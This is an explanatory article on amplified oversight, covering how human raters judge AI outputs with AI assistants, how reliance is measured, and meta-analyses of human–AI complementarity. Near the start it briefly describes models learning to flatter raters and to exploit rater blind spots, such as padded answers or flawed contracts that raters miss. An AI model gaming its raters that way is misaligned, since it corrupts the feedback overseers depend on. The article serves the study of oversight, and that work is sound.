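# Human–AI complementarity in amplified oversight: how raters use weak AI assistants, and how to combine the two

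## What is complementarity between human raters and AI assistants?

Human–AI complementarity means that people and an AI system judge more accurately together than either would alone. The term comes from research on human–computer interaction, much of which studied people using a computer's advice to judge things such as whether a defendant will reoffend or what a photograph shows. AI safety researchers use the term more narrowly, for people judging the outputs of AI systems with help from an AI. Companies that train AI systems rely on human raters to judge these outputs, but raters now see outputs they cannot judge well unaided. The obvious source of help is another AI system, which is itself often wrong.

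### What raters do

A rater is a person who judges AI outputs. Often, the rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Other raters check whether a statement is true or whether a reply is safe to give.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI systems safe, explains why developers want such judgements. A language model is first trained to continue text, and after this training it often does not behave as a chatbot should. People could write good answers for it to imitate, but writing them is slow, and a single good answer doesn't show what makes one reply better than another. Judging existing replies is quicker and cheaper, and it provides that comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such preferences and train a second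 model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

A rater's error can therefore end up in the finished system. Random errors largely average out over thousands of ratings, but if raters all err in the same direction, the reward model learns the error and the language model learns to produce answers that score well under it. Shah and colleagues give the example of reward models that tend to score longer answers higher even when the extra length adds nothing, perhaps because informative answers are often long, and perhaps also because tired raters assume that longer is better. Models may also learn to flatter because some raters prefer answers that agree with them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral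 blind spots as further sources of systematic error.

According to UK AISI, human judgement is also used outside training itself, to choose training data, audit AI systems and supervise them while they carry out tasks. Developers already give some of this work to AI raters, which are AI systems that make the judgements themselves. Oversight today still "bottoms out in human judgement", as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) puts it, because people write the rules for those systems or check their results.

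### When the output is too hard to check

RLHF works because judging is usually easier than doing. Most people can recognize a good joke even if they can't write one. But some outputs are hard for people to judge. Shah and colleagues give two examples: a move by AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human, and a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a rater misses a flaw in the contract and marks it as good, training rewards the system for writing contracts with the kinds of flaws that raters miss.

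For the contract, Shah and colleagues propose a second AI that looks for flaws. It does the searching, which takes the most effort, and picks out a few lines. The lawyer then only has to decide whether those lines defeat the client's purpose. Researchers have tried several forms of this assistance. In the simplest, the rater reads an AI-written critique next to the output. In debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, each trying to expose the other's errors.

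Amplified oversight is a family of methods that use AI to help people judge AI outputs they could not judge well unaided. The ideal, according to Shah and colleagues, is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for producing the output and could reflect on the decision without limit. In practice, an AI critic reviewing a contract may object to a sound clause or miss a bad one, and a lawyer who could not check the contract may be unable to check the critique either.

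### Why "amplified" rather than "scalable"

Amplified oversight is still more commonly known by its older name, scalable oversight, which people have used for two different problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A tool that lets one person skim a million simple outputs would help only with the first problem.

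Google DeepMind's safety team wanted a name for the second problem only, so Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, called their work amplified oversight. They described its aim as good supervision of "any single situation", which did not necessarily include scaling to large numbers of situations, as monitoring does. The team's 2025 plan kept the term. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, credit both documents with introducing it and give the same reason: "scalable" can suggest a large number of inputs. As late as July 2024, Bridgers, a member of the team, presented the same line of research in a talk titled *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024). Shi and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms.

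### One sentence, two ways of combining judgements

Jain and colleagues studied fact-checking using 1,918 sentences from real conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot. In an example they give as representative, a user asks why some lakes are green. The chatbot explains that phosphorus and nitrogen cause algae blooms, then says, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." To judge whether that sentence is true, a rater working alone has to read back to find out which elements it refers to, search the web, weigh the results and choose a verdict.

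With rater assistance, the rater sees AI output but still makes the final decision. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for each, selects quotations from the pages it finds, explains how the quotations bear on the claims, and gives a verdict with a confidence figure. In their sample output, the assistant splits a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C into the claims that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs in a day. It then cites a health page giving 40 mg a day as the adult requirement and a nutrient database giving 58.8 mg per 100 g of fruit, and gives the verdict "Accurate" at 95% confidence. A designer can show the rater all of this or only the sources. More limited help, such as a critique of the sentence, would also count as rater assistance.

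In hybridisation, the human rater and the AI rater each check the sentence about algae without seeing the other's answer, and a rule then determines the final verdict. Some rules blend the two answers. Others choose between them item by item, usually based on the AI's confidence. If the AI's confidence in "Accurate" exceeds a threshold, the AI's verdict is used. Otherwise the sentence joins the low-confidence set, which goes to a person.

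Designers can use both methods at once, but this can be awkward because the rater who receives the low-confidence set may also get an assistant, and that assistant may be the same AI whose verdicts on that set were considered too uncertain to use.

Complementarity can only be judged over many sentences. Either arrangement achieves it if it does better than both the rater alone and the AI alone. Raters with an assistant may well do better than raters without one, but if the AI would have done better still by itself, the team has not achieved complementarity, and on accuracy alone there would be no reason to keep the rater. In an early success, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with an unreliable AI model substantially outperformed both the model alone and their own unaided efforts on two sets of hard questions. Later attempts on a wider range of tasks have been less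 encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found only modest gains on 1,886 items from several fields.

Any gain depends on people and AI making different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how different they are on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Groups of three raters, each group giving its most common answer, were right on 62.5% of the items, and an AI model on 65.3%. Behind these similar totals lay a good deal of disagreement:

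| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Raters wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A rule that always picked the right answer when either the raters or the AI had it would score 78.0%, the sum of every cell but the last. This is the most that any rule for choosing between them could score. If the raters had been right only where the AI was also right, the 12.7% of cases where only the raters were right would have been zero, and no such rule could have improved on the AI. In practice, a rule has to choose without knowing which side is right, and the rules that Shi and colleagues tried added little on average.

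### How researchers score the judgements

Researchers measure a rater's accuracy against golden labels, which are the answers that a study treats as true, usually because trained experts gave them. Jain and colleagues collected verdicts on each sentence from three people with special training in fact-checking and used the majority verdict as the label. "Accuracy" in such a study means agreement with the experts. They can be wrong, although Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate.

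Majority vote, the rule that combined three opinions into one golden label, can also combine the judgements of ordinary raters. It takes the most common answer among several judgements of the same item, so one person's mistake does not decide the result. In the fact-checking study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. Comparisons between people and AI therefore depend on whether human accuracy is measured for individuals or for groups.

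Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with faulty formatting, and took the most common verdict among the rest as the AI's answer. The AI's confidence was the share of these usable runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 27 of 30 usable runs return "Accurate", the AI's answer is "Accurate" with a confidence of 0.9. The confidence cannot fall below 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts.

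Calibration and discrimination are two properties of confidence scores that are easily confused. Confidence is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that 70% of the items given 70% confidence turn out to be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than luck. An AI that is right on 65% of all items and reports 65% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence can't be used to choose which items to send to a person.

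Hybridisation by confidence therefore needs discrimination above all. Jain and colleagues attribute their success partly to the model being fairly well calibrated, but its accuracy also rose with its confidence, so it had some discrimination too. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling their models' confidence to match accuracy better overall did not necessarily make the models better at identifying their own errors. This is to be expected, since a rescaling that keeps the items in the same order of confidence does not change discrimination.

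### Two senses of "weak"

Writing on oversight is full of weak supervisors and weak assistants, and the word does not always compare the same two things.

In most of the literature, "weak" describes the overseer relative to the system it oversees. The overseer may be a small model or a person. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says the field aims to design protocols by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses the word the same way for AI systems that supervise more capable ones.

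The other comparison is between an assistant and the rater who uses it. A weak assistant in this sense is less accurate than the rater on the items in question, regardless of how it compares with the system being supervised. Jain and colleagues built their assistant on Gemini 1.5 Pro and used it to check sentences from the Gemini chatbot of late 2023 and early 2024, so it was probably no weaker than the system it was checking. It was also not weaker than the raters overall. Bridgers describes the arrangement as a sandwich, with the raters at the bottom, the assistant above them and expert fact-checkers on top.

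The phrase "on the items in question" matters because whether the AI or the raters are more accurate can change from one set of items to another. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the raters' majority vote 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. These figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time on the other 1,638 sentences, which make up most of the set and so largely determine its overall accuracy. An assistant can therefore be more accurate than raters overall but less accurate on the items where its confidence is low, which are the items hybridisation sends to people.

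On those 280 sentences, which people also find difficult, the assistant is wrong about two times in five. A rater who ignored it altogether would lose its correct advice the other three times. The rater has to tell good advice from bad without seeing the golden label, and can fail by following the assistant when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by not using it when it is right (under-reliance).

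## How can over-reliance and under-reliance be measured?

Measuring over-reliance requires an estimate of what the rater would have answered alone. If a chatbot has written a false sentence, the assistant's verdict is "Accurate", and the rater marks the sentence as accurate, the rater may have followed bad advice. But they may have believed the sentence before seeing the advice, in which case the assistant did no harm. To estimate the unaided answer, researchers either ask the same rater before showing the advice or ask other raters who work without the assistant. A third approach compares the rater's performance with the best that anyone could have achieved with the same information.

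Asking raters how much they trust the assistant does not measure how much they rely on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines reliance as behaviour and notes that it can differ from trust. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that taking the advice is the best option. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither figure shows whether people were right to follow the AI, and the review found no consensus on a better measure.

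### Asking the rater twice

The most direct method is to have the rater answer, see the advice, and answer again. Twenty of the 22 experiments did this. For a question with two possible answers, there are eight possible outcomes, and researchers score them in different ways:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Scored without the first answer | Scored by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |
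| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

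The top row shows why the first answer matters. Without it, a rater who was wrong all along counts as over-reliant. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four rows in which rater and assistant agree from the start, because an unchanged answer there could reflect reliance on either. From the other four they build two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the items where the rater was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share on which the rater switched to the right answer.
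- Relative self-reliance: of the items where the rater was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share on which the rater kept the right answer.

A rater who copies every piece of advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. One who ignores all advice scores the reverse, so neither ratio is very informative alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes how some researchers use odds ratios instead of proportions, calculated from the same three pieces of information.

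Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict. The others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the verdict. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted this as severe under-reliance combined with a good ability to reject wrong advice.

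The second half of that reading is doubtful. Participants kept 71.9% of their right answers against wrong advice and gave up the other 28.1%, so they switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice (29.6%). They resisted bad advice because they seldom switched at all, and there is little sign that they could recognize it. With explanations, they switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, which is at least some sign that they could tell the two apart.

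The claim that participants under-relied on the AI also calls for caution. The AI was normally right on 86% of reviews, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Participants in the group without explanations were right 55.5% of the time on their own, so they would do better on average by keeping their own answers than by adopting the AI's. Yet the ratio counts it as a failure every time a participant rejected correct advice.

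To get from the ratios to accuracy, one also has to know how common each kind of disagreement is. Assuming that raters don't change their answers when the assistant agrees with them, Schemmer and colleagues give this condition for complementarity:

*relative self-reliance × (items only the rater got right at first) > (1 − relative AI reliance) × (items only the assistant got right)*

The left side is what the rater rescues from the assistant's mistakes, and the right side is the good advice the rater throws away. This is enough for beating the assistant, but complementarity also requires beating the unaided rater, which gives a second condition:

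*relative AI reliance × (items only the assistant got right) > (1 − relative self-reliance) × (items only the rater got right at first)*

In the hotel experiment, participants who received the AI's advice without explanations scored 53.9%, above the AI's 50% but slightly below the 55.5% they had scored before seeing the advice.

A drawback of asking twice is that the first answer can influence the second. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that participants became anchored to their first answers, which may partly explain why so few switched. They also cite evidence that thinking alone first can reduce over-reliance. In fact-checking, raters would have to search the web and reach a verdict before seeing the assistant's output, so the assistant couldn't save them that work. The method also works poorly for an assistant that shows only sources, because it gives raters no verdict to switch to.

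The ratios also don't capture harm on items that the rater and the assistant both get wrong, which made up 22.0% of the items in the comparison by Shi and colleagues. If an assistant makes a rater more confident in a shared mistake, neither ratio changes.

### Comparing raters with and without the assistant

Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different forms of assistance, and one group none, without asking anyone for a first answer. They then split the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right. They define over-reliance as assisted raters making more errors than unassisted raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong, and they tested for it with a regression that allowed for differences in raters' ability.

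On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individual raters in the unassisted group were right 67.3% of the time. Their accuracy was 71.3% where the assistant was right and 61.5% where it was wrong, so the sentences it got wrong were also somewhat harder for people. The 61.5% figure is the baseline for measuring over-reliance, because it accounts for the errors people make without an assistant. If a group with an assistant scored 55% on the sentences the assistant got wrong, the assistant would have lowered the group's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points.

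Jain and colleagues make no such allowance when they measure under-reliance. They count every error on a sentence the assistant got right. No form of assistance brought raters to 100% on these sentences, so the paper reports under-reliance in every assisted group. But unassisted raters got 28.7% of these sentences wrong, so the same measure would count them as under-relying on an assistant they never saw. Some assisted groups saw only search results or quotations, without a verdict. A rater in one of these groups could use everything on the screen, still reach the wrong conclusion, and be counted as under-relying. Jain and colleagues also scored "Can't confidently assess" as an error, so a rater who abstained counts as under-relying too.

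A fairer figure would be the share of avoidable errors that the assistance removed. If unassisted raters are right on 70% of the items the assistant gets right, and assisted raters on 85%, the assistance has removed half of the errors it could have. This measure is close to relative AI reliance, but it compares groups of raters instead of measuring change within one person.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge another problem with splitting sentences by whether the assistant's verdict is correct. An assistant may find a sound source and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who reads the source and reaches the right answer has benefited from relying on the assistant, but the sentence is counted among those where reliance is supposed to be dangerous. To separate helpful reliance from harmful reliance, someone would have to check each step of the assistant's work as well as its verdict.

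Group averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If ten raters abandon the right answer because of an assistant's verdict, while ten others reach it because of the assistant's sources, average accuracy stays the same and the comparison shows no over-reliance.

When most of the advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will make their reliance look better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made people follow advice more, and this effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the gain in appropriate decisions as evidence that people had become better at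 telling right advice from wrong.

### When should a rater give way?

The measures so far classify a decision as good or bad by its outcome. But a rater has to decide before knowing whether the advice is correct, and can reasonably follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a rater answers two-choice questions correctly 70% of the time and an assistant does so 60% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. Out of 100 questions, only the rater will be right on 28 (0.7 × 0.4) and only the assistant on 18 (0.3 × 0.6). The rater will therefore be right on 28 of the 46 questions where they disagree, or 61%, and should keep their own answer in those cases.

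Now let the assistant be right 80% of the time. The rater alone is right on 14 questions and the assistant alone on 24. The rater is right in only 14 of 38 disagreements, or 37%, and should switch. If *p* is the rater's accuracy and *q* the assistant's, the chance that the rater is right when they disagree is

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

This is above one half exactly when *p* is greater than *q*. The same rule holds when the rater and assistant tend to make the same mistakes, although the percentages change, because the number of questions only the rater gets right minus the number only the assistant gets right always equals the difference between their total scores. For the 280 low-confidence sentences, where errors overlapped somewhat, the averages above imply that an unassisted rater who disagreed with the assistant would be right about 58% of the time.

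Raters who apply the rule correctly can still rely on the assistant too much or too little if they misjudge their own accuracy. If the 70% rater believes they are 90% accurate and works with the 80% assistant, they expect to be right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%, so they never switch. Their overconfidence leads to under-reliance, and they stay at 70% when following the assistant would have given them 80%. If the same rater thought they were no better than a coin toss, they would over-rely on the 60% assistant, deferring to it and dropping from 70% to 60%.

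Even a rater with accurate beliefs can't achieve complementarity here. A rater who always keeps their own answer scores 70%, and one who always follows the assistant gets the assistant's score, so the best available result equals the better of the two. To do better, the rater has to know something about the particular question, such as that the topic is unfamiliar to them or that the assistant's source looks poor.

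### Comparing raters with the best possible rater

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build a measure on this idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person takes the AI's answer. They also calculate two reference scores. The baseline is the person's score alone or the AI's score alone, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses between them every time. A person over-relies if they follow the AI in more disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they follow it in fewer.

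In an invented example, the rater is again right on 70% of questions and the assistant on 60%, with independent errors. But the rater is 90% accurate on half of the questions and 50% accurate on the other half, and can tell which half a question belongs to. The best rule is for the rater to keep their own answer on the first half and follow the assistant on the second. This gives an accuracy of 75%, five points above the 70% baseline, even though the assistant is weaker than the rater overall.

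| What the rater does | Disagreements in which the rater follows | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Switches on the uncertain half | 54% | 83% | 64% | 75.0% |
| Switches just as often, but at random | 54% | 54% | 46% | 64.6% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Even the ideal rater has a relative self-reliance of only 64%. Out of 100 questions, they give up 10 right answers to gain 15, and a measure based on outcomes would count those 10 as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld with the distinction between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by its strategy.

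Guo and colleagues divide a rater's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. It equals the benchmark minus the best score possible when following the AI exactly as often as the rater does. The rest of the shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. They express both losses as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark, although percentage points are easier to understand in this example.

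The rater who never switches loses five points, all from reliance loss. The random switcher follows the assistant exactly as often as the ideal rater, so they have no reliance loss, but they lose 10.4 points to poor discrimination and do worse than they would with no assistant. Telling them to trust the assistant less could at best return them to 70%. To reach 75%, they would have to learn when to switch.

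The division can change how we interpret an experiment. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the law-school admission test, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, which led Bansal and colleagues to suspect over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

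In a second reanalysis, of a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown complementarity, whatever the participants did.

A third reanalysis covers a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Only some were asked for a prediction before seeing the AI's. Those who answered first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. This supports the worry that asking for a first answer changes the behaviour it is meant to measure.

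The benchmark in this approach is hard to calculate. In principle, it depends on how often each side is right on questions that look like this one, which can't be estimated from the data when every question is a different piece of text. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues instead treat the collected answers as everything there is to know, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the right answer to each question. For the comparison by Shi and colleagues, this method would put the benchmark at 78.0%, the score for always picking the right side. Some of the measured discrimination loss may therefore reflect information that no participant could have had. Guo and colleagues call the result an upper bound. They also grouped similar questions to get a lower bound, and report that their conclusions held. Poor discrimination is probably a real part of the shortfall in these experiments,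 but its size is uncertain.

### The break-even rule

A developer who is deciding whether to give raters an assistant can do without an ideal decision-maker. Suppose assistance adds *G* percentage points to raters' accuracy on the items the assistant gets right and costs *L* points on those it gets wrong. If the assistant is right on a share *a* of the items, the net effect is

*aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*

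This is positive only if *a* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is the break-even accuracy.

Suppose one hypothetical design shows the rater a confident verdict, with *G* = 10 and *L* = 15, and another shows only sources, with *G* = 6 and *L* = 2. The verdict breaks even when the assistant is right on 60% of items, and the sources break even at 25%. If the assistant is right on 90% of the full set, the verdict adds 7.5 points and the sources add 5.2. On a set of hard items where the assistant is right only half the time, the verdict subtracts 2.5 points and the sources still add 2. A developer who tested both designs on the full set would choose the verdict, even though the sources work better on the hard items. An assistant that helps when it is right and does no harm when it is wrong (*L* = 0) is useful at any accuracy above zero.

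Unassisted accuracy limits *G* and *L*, because assistance can't correct more errors than raters make or overturn more right answers than they give. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the limits were 28.7 points for *G* and 61.5 for *L*. A rater who copied every verdict would reach both limits, so copying would break even only if the assistant were 68% accurate. The assistant was right on 60.5% of those sentences, so copying it would have lowered a rater's accuracy from 67.3% to 60.5%.

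*G* and *L* are not fixed for a given assistant. If raters learn that the assistant is usually right, they may check it less, and *L* will grow even as the assistant's errors become rarer. Both therefore have to be measured with raters and items like those the developer will use the assistant with. Breaking even is also not enough for complementarity. If raters alone are right 75% of the time, the confident verdict would bring them only to 82.5%, below the verdict's own accuracy of 90%.

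## How often do assisted raters beat the assistant working alone?

In most published experiments, people judge better with an AI assistant than without one. But when the assistant is more accurate than they are, they usually score between their own unaided result and the assistant's. People who beat both tend to have been more accurate than the assistant to begin with, or to have known things it did not.

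### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started from 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Many experiments tested several versions of an AI system, so there were 370 comparisons in total.

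Some of these experiments measured accuracy, and others measured error or quality. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' scores vary. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 percentage points.

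People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the ten-point scale, they scored about six points higher than unaided people and about two points lower than the better of the two alone. An organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better, on average, to use only the stronger one.

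This average is a poor guide to any single case because results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain. *Confirmation bias* points out that the loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. Using the higher of two measured scores as the baseline also makes it slightly too high, because that choice favours whichever side was lucky in that experiment. Journals probably prefer to publish successful combinations, though, which would make the average look better than it should.

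Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older AI that could not hold a conversation or write out an argument. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrank the difference to −0.20.

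The other comparisons, more than nine in ten, could not have revealed that the AI would have done better without the person.

AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, so its figures need more caution than those of an ordinary review. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. Errors of this size could shift the estimate, but they are unlikely to explain why two sets of studies with little overlap found effects in the same direction.

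### Which side is stronger

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46 against the better of the two), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Yet people improved most over their own unaided scores when the AI was better than they were (*g* = 0.74), which is also when there is least reason, on accuracy alone, to keep a human rater.

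This is partly because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who is more accurate than the AI can match the better of the two just by ignoring the advice, while a less accurate person has to improve on their own accuracy to match the AI.

Another reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They point to a study that used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In one, people looked for fake hotel reviews, and in another they identified birds in photographs. The first three rows below are the study's results. The last two are estimates that assume people's errors were independent of the AI's and that people never changed an answer the AI agreed with.

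| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Disagreements in which people chose the right side | 60% | 86% |
| The same, if they had always sided with whoever was more accurate overall | 69% | 61% |

With only the advantage of a higher starting point, people would have scored 81% on the birds. They did much better because they picked the right side in about six disagreements out of seven. On the hotel reviews, they would have done better to copy the AI every time. The reason may be that someone who knows birds can check the AI's answer against the photograph, whereas hardly anyone can tell a fake review from a real one. Some participants were also told how accurate the AI was on each type of item, which may have helped.

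A very strong assistant may also make people less inclined to correct it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this a "dominance trap" in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, based on seven medical case studies. When the AI was far more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians tended to intervene less, and the combination missed corrections that could have helped it outperform the AI alone.

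The result also depends on the kind of task. When people had to choose between fixed options, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), although with only 34 comparisons that gain could be due to chance. Rating AI outputs nearly always means choosing between fixed options, so the first result is the relevant one. However, the difference between tasks may partly reflect how good people and AI are at each, relative to one another. In the 2026 analysis, generative AI was much better than people at decisions but about as good as them at creating things.

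Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. This fits the law-school admission test experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Accepting more advice moves a person's score towards the assistant's. That could also be why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that studies with explanations showed larger gains over unaided people. They describe that finding as exploratory because studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

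### Chatting with an unreliable model

The best-known success in oversight research is an experiment by Bowman and colleagues. They hired ten people through a data-labelling company, five for each of two tasks, and gave each person 100 questions. One task used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which required specialist knowledge. The other, QuALITY, asked about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Participants could question an AI assistant freely. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

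These scores leave out one person from each task. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% without help, against 57% for the other four. On the stories, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both excluded people also beat the model's best result. Excluding them fits Bowman and colleagues' aim of studying people who lack the skills to oversee a model, but it makes the 36-point improvement look larger than it would have been for everyone they hired, and it leaves only four people per task. The exclusions probably don't explain the 10-point lead over the model, because including these two people would most likely have raised the assisted scores.

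Bowman and colleagues thought participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. *Confirmation bias* tested this by going back to the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong answer. They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

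The reanalysis suggests that some of the gain could have come from raters giving their own answer when they knew it and going with the model's when they didn't. A nurse, for example, might answer a question about wound care herself and copy the model's answer to one about contract law. Over many questions, she can beat both the model and her own unaided score without ever spotting a mistake in anything the model wrote.

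The transcripts don't prove this happened. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if questioning the model helped. The strategy also can't explain the gain on the stories, where participants had no time to read the text and conversation length made no difference.

The nurse's results would still count as complementarity, but her strategy has a weakness as oversight because nobody checks the model on the questions where she defers to it. It also works only as long as she has knowledge that the model lacks, and newer models have more knowledge.

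### Questions on which people have no head start

*Confirmation bias* also reports two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from memory. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language).

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave each person three questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly and one that it got wrong. Participants answered each question, chatted with the model, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right and had tips based on what had worked for Bowman's participants, but they could not search the web. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's 75%.

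The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and *Confirmation bias* reports that participants got 72 of those right. Their overall score of 71% means that they also missed about 100 of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly, so they lost more of its correct answers than they fixed of its errors.

In 20 of the 72 successes, participants didn't have to work out the answer, because the model gave it during the chat, though it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

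Half of the participants also read an argument for each of the two answers before the chat. They scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's 75%, while the others scored 69%. The arguments seemed to help on the questions the model got wrong, but that comparison was not planned. In the planned test, the arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

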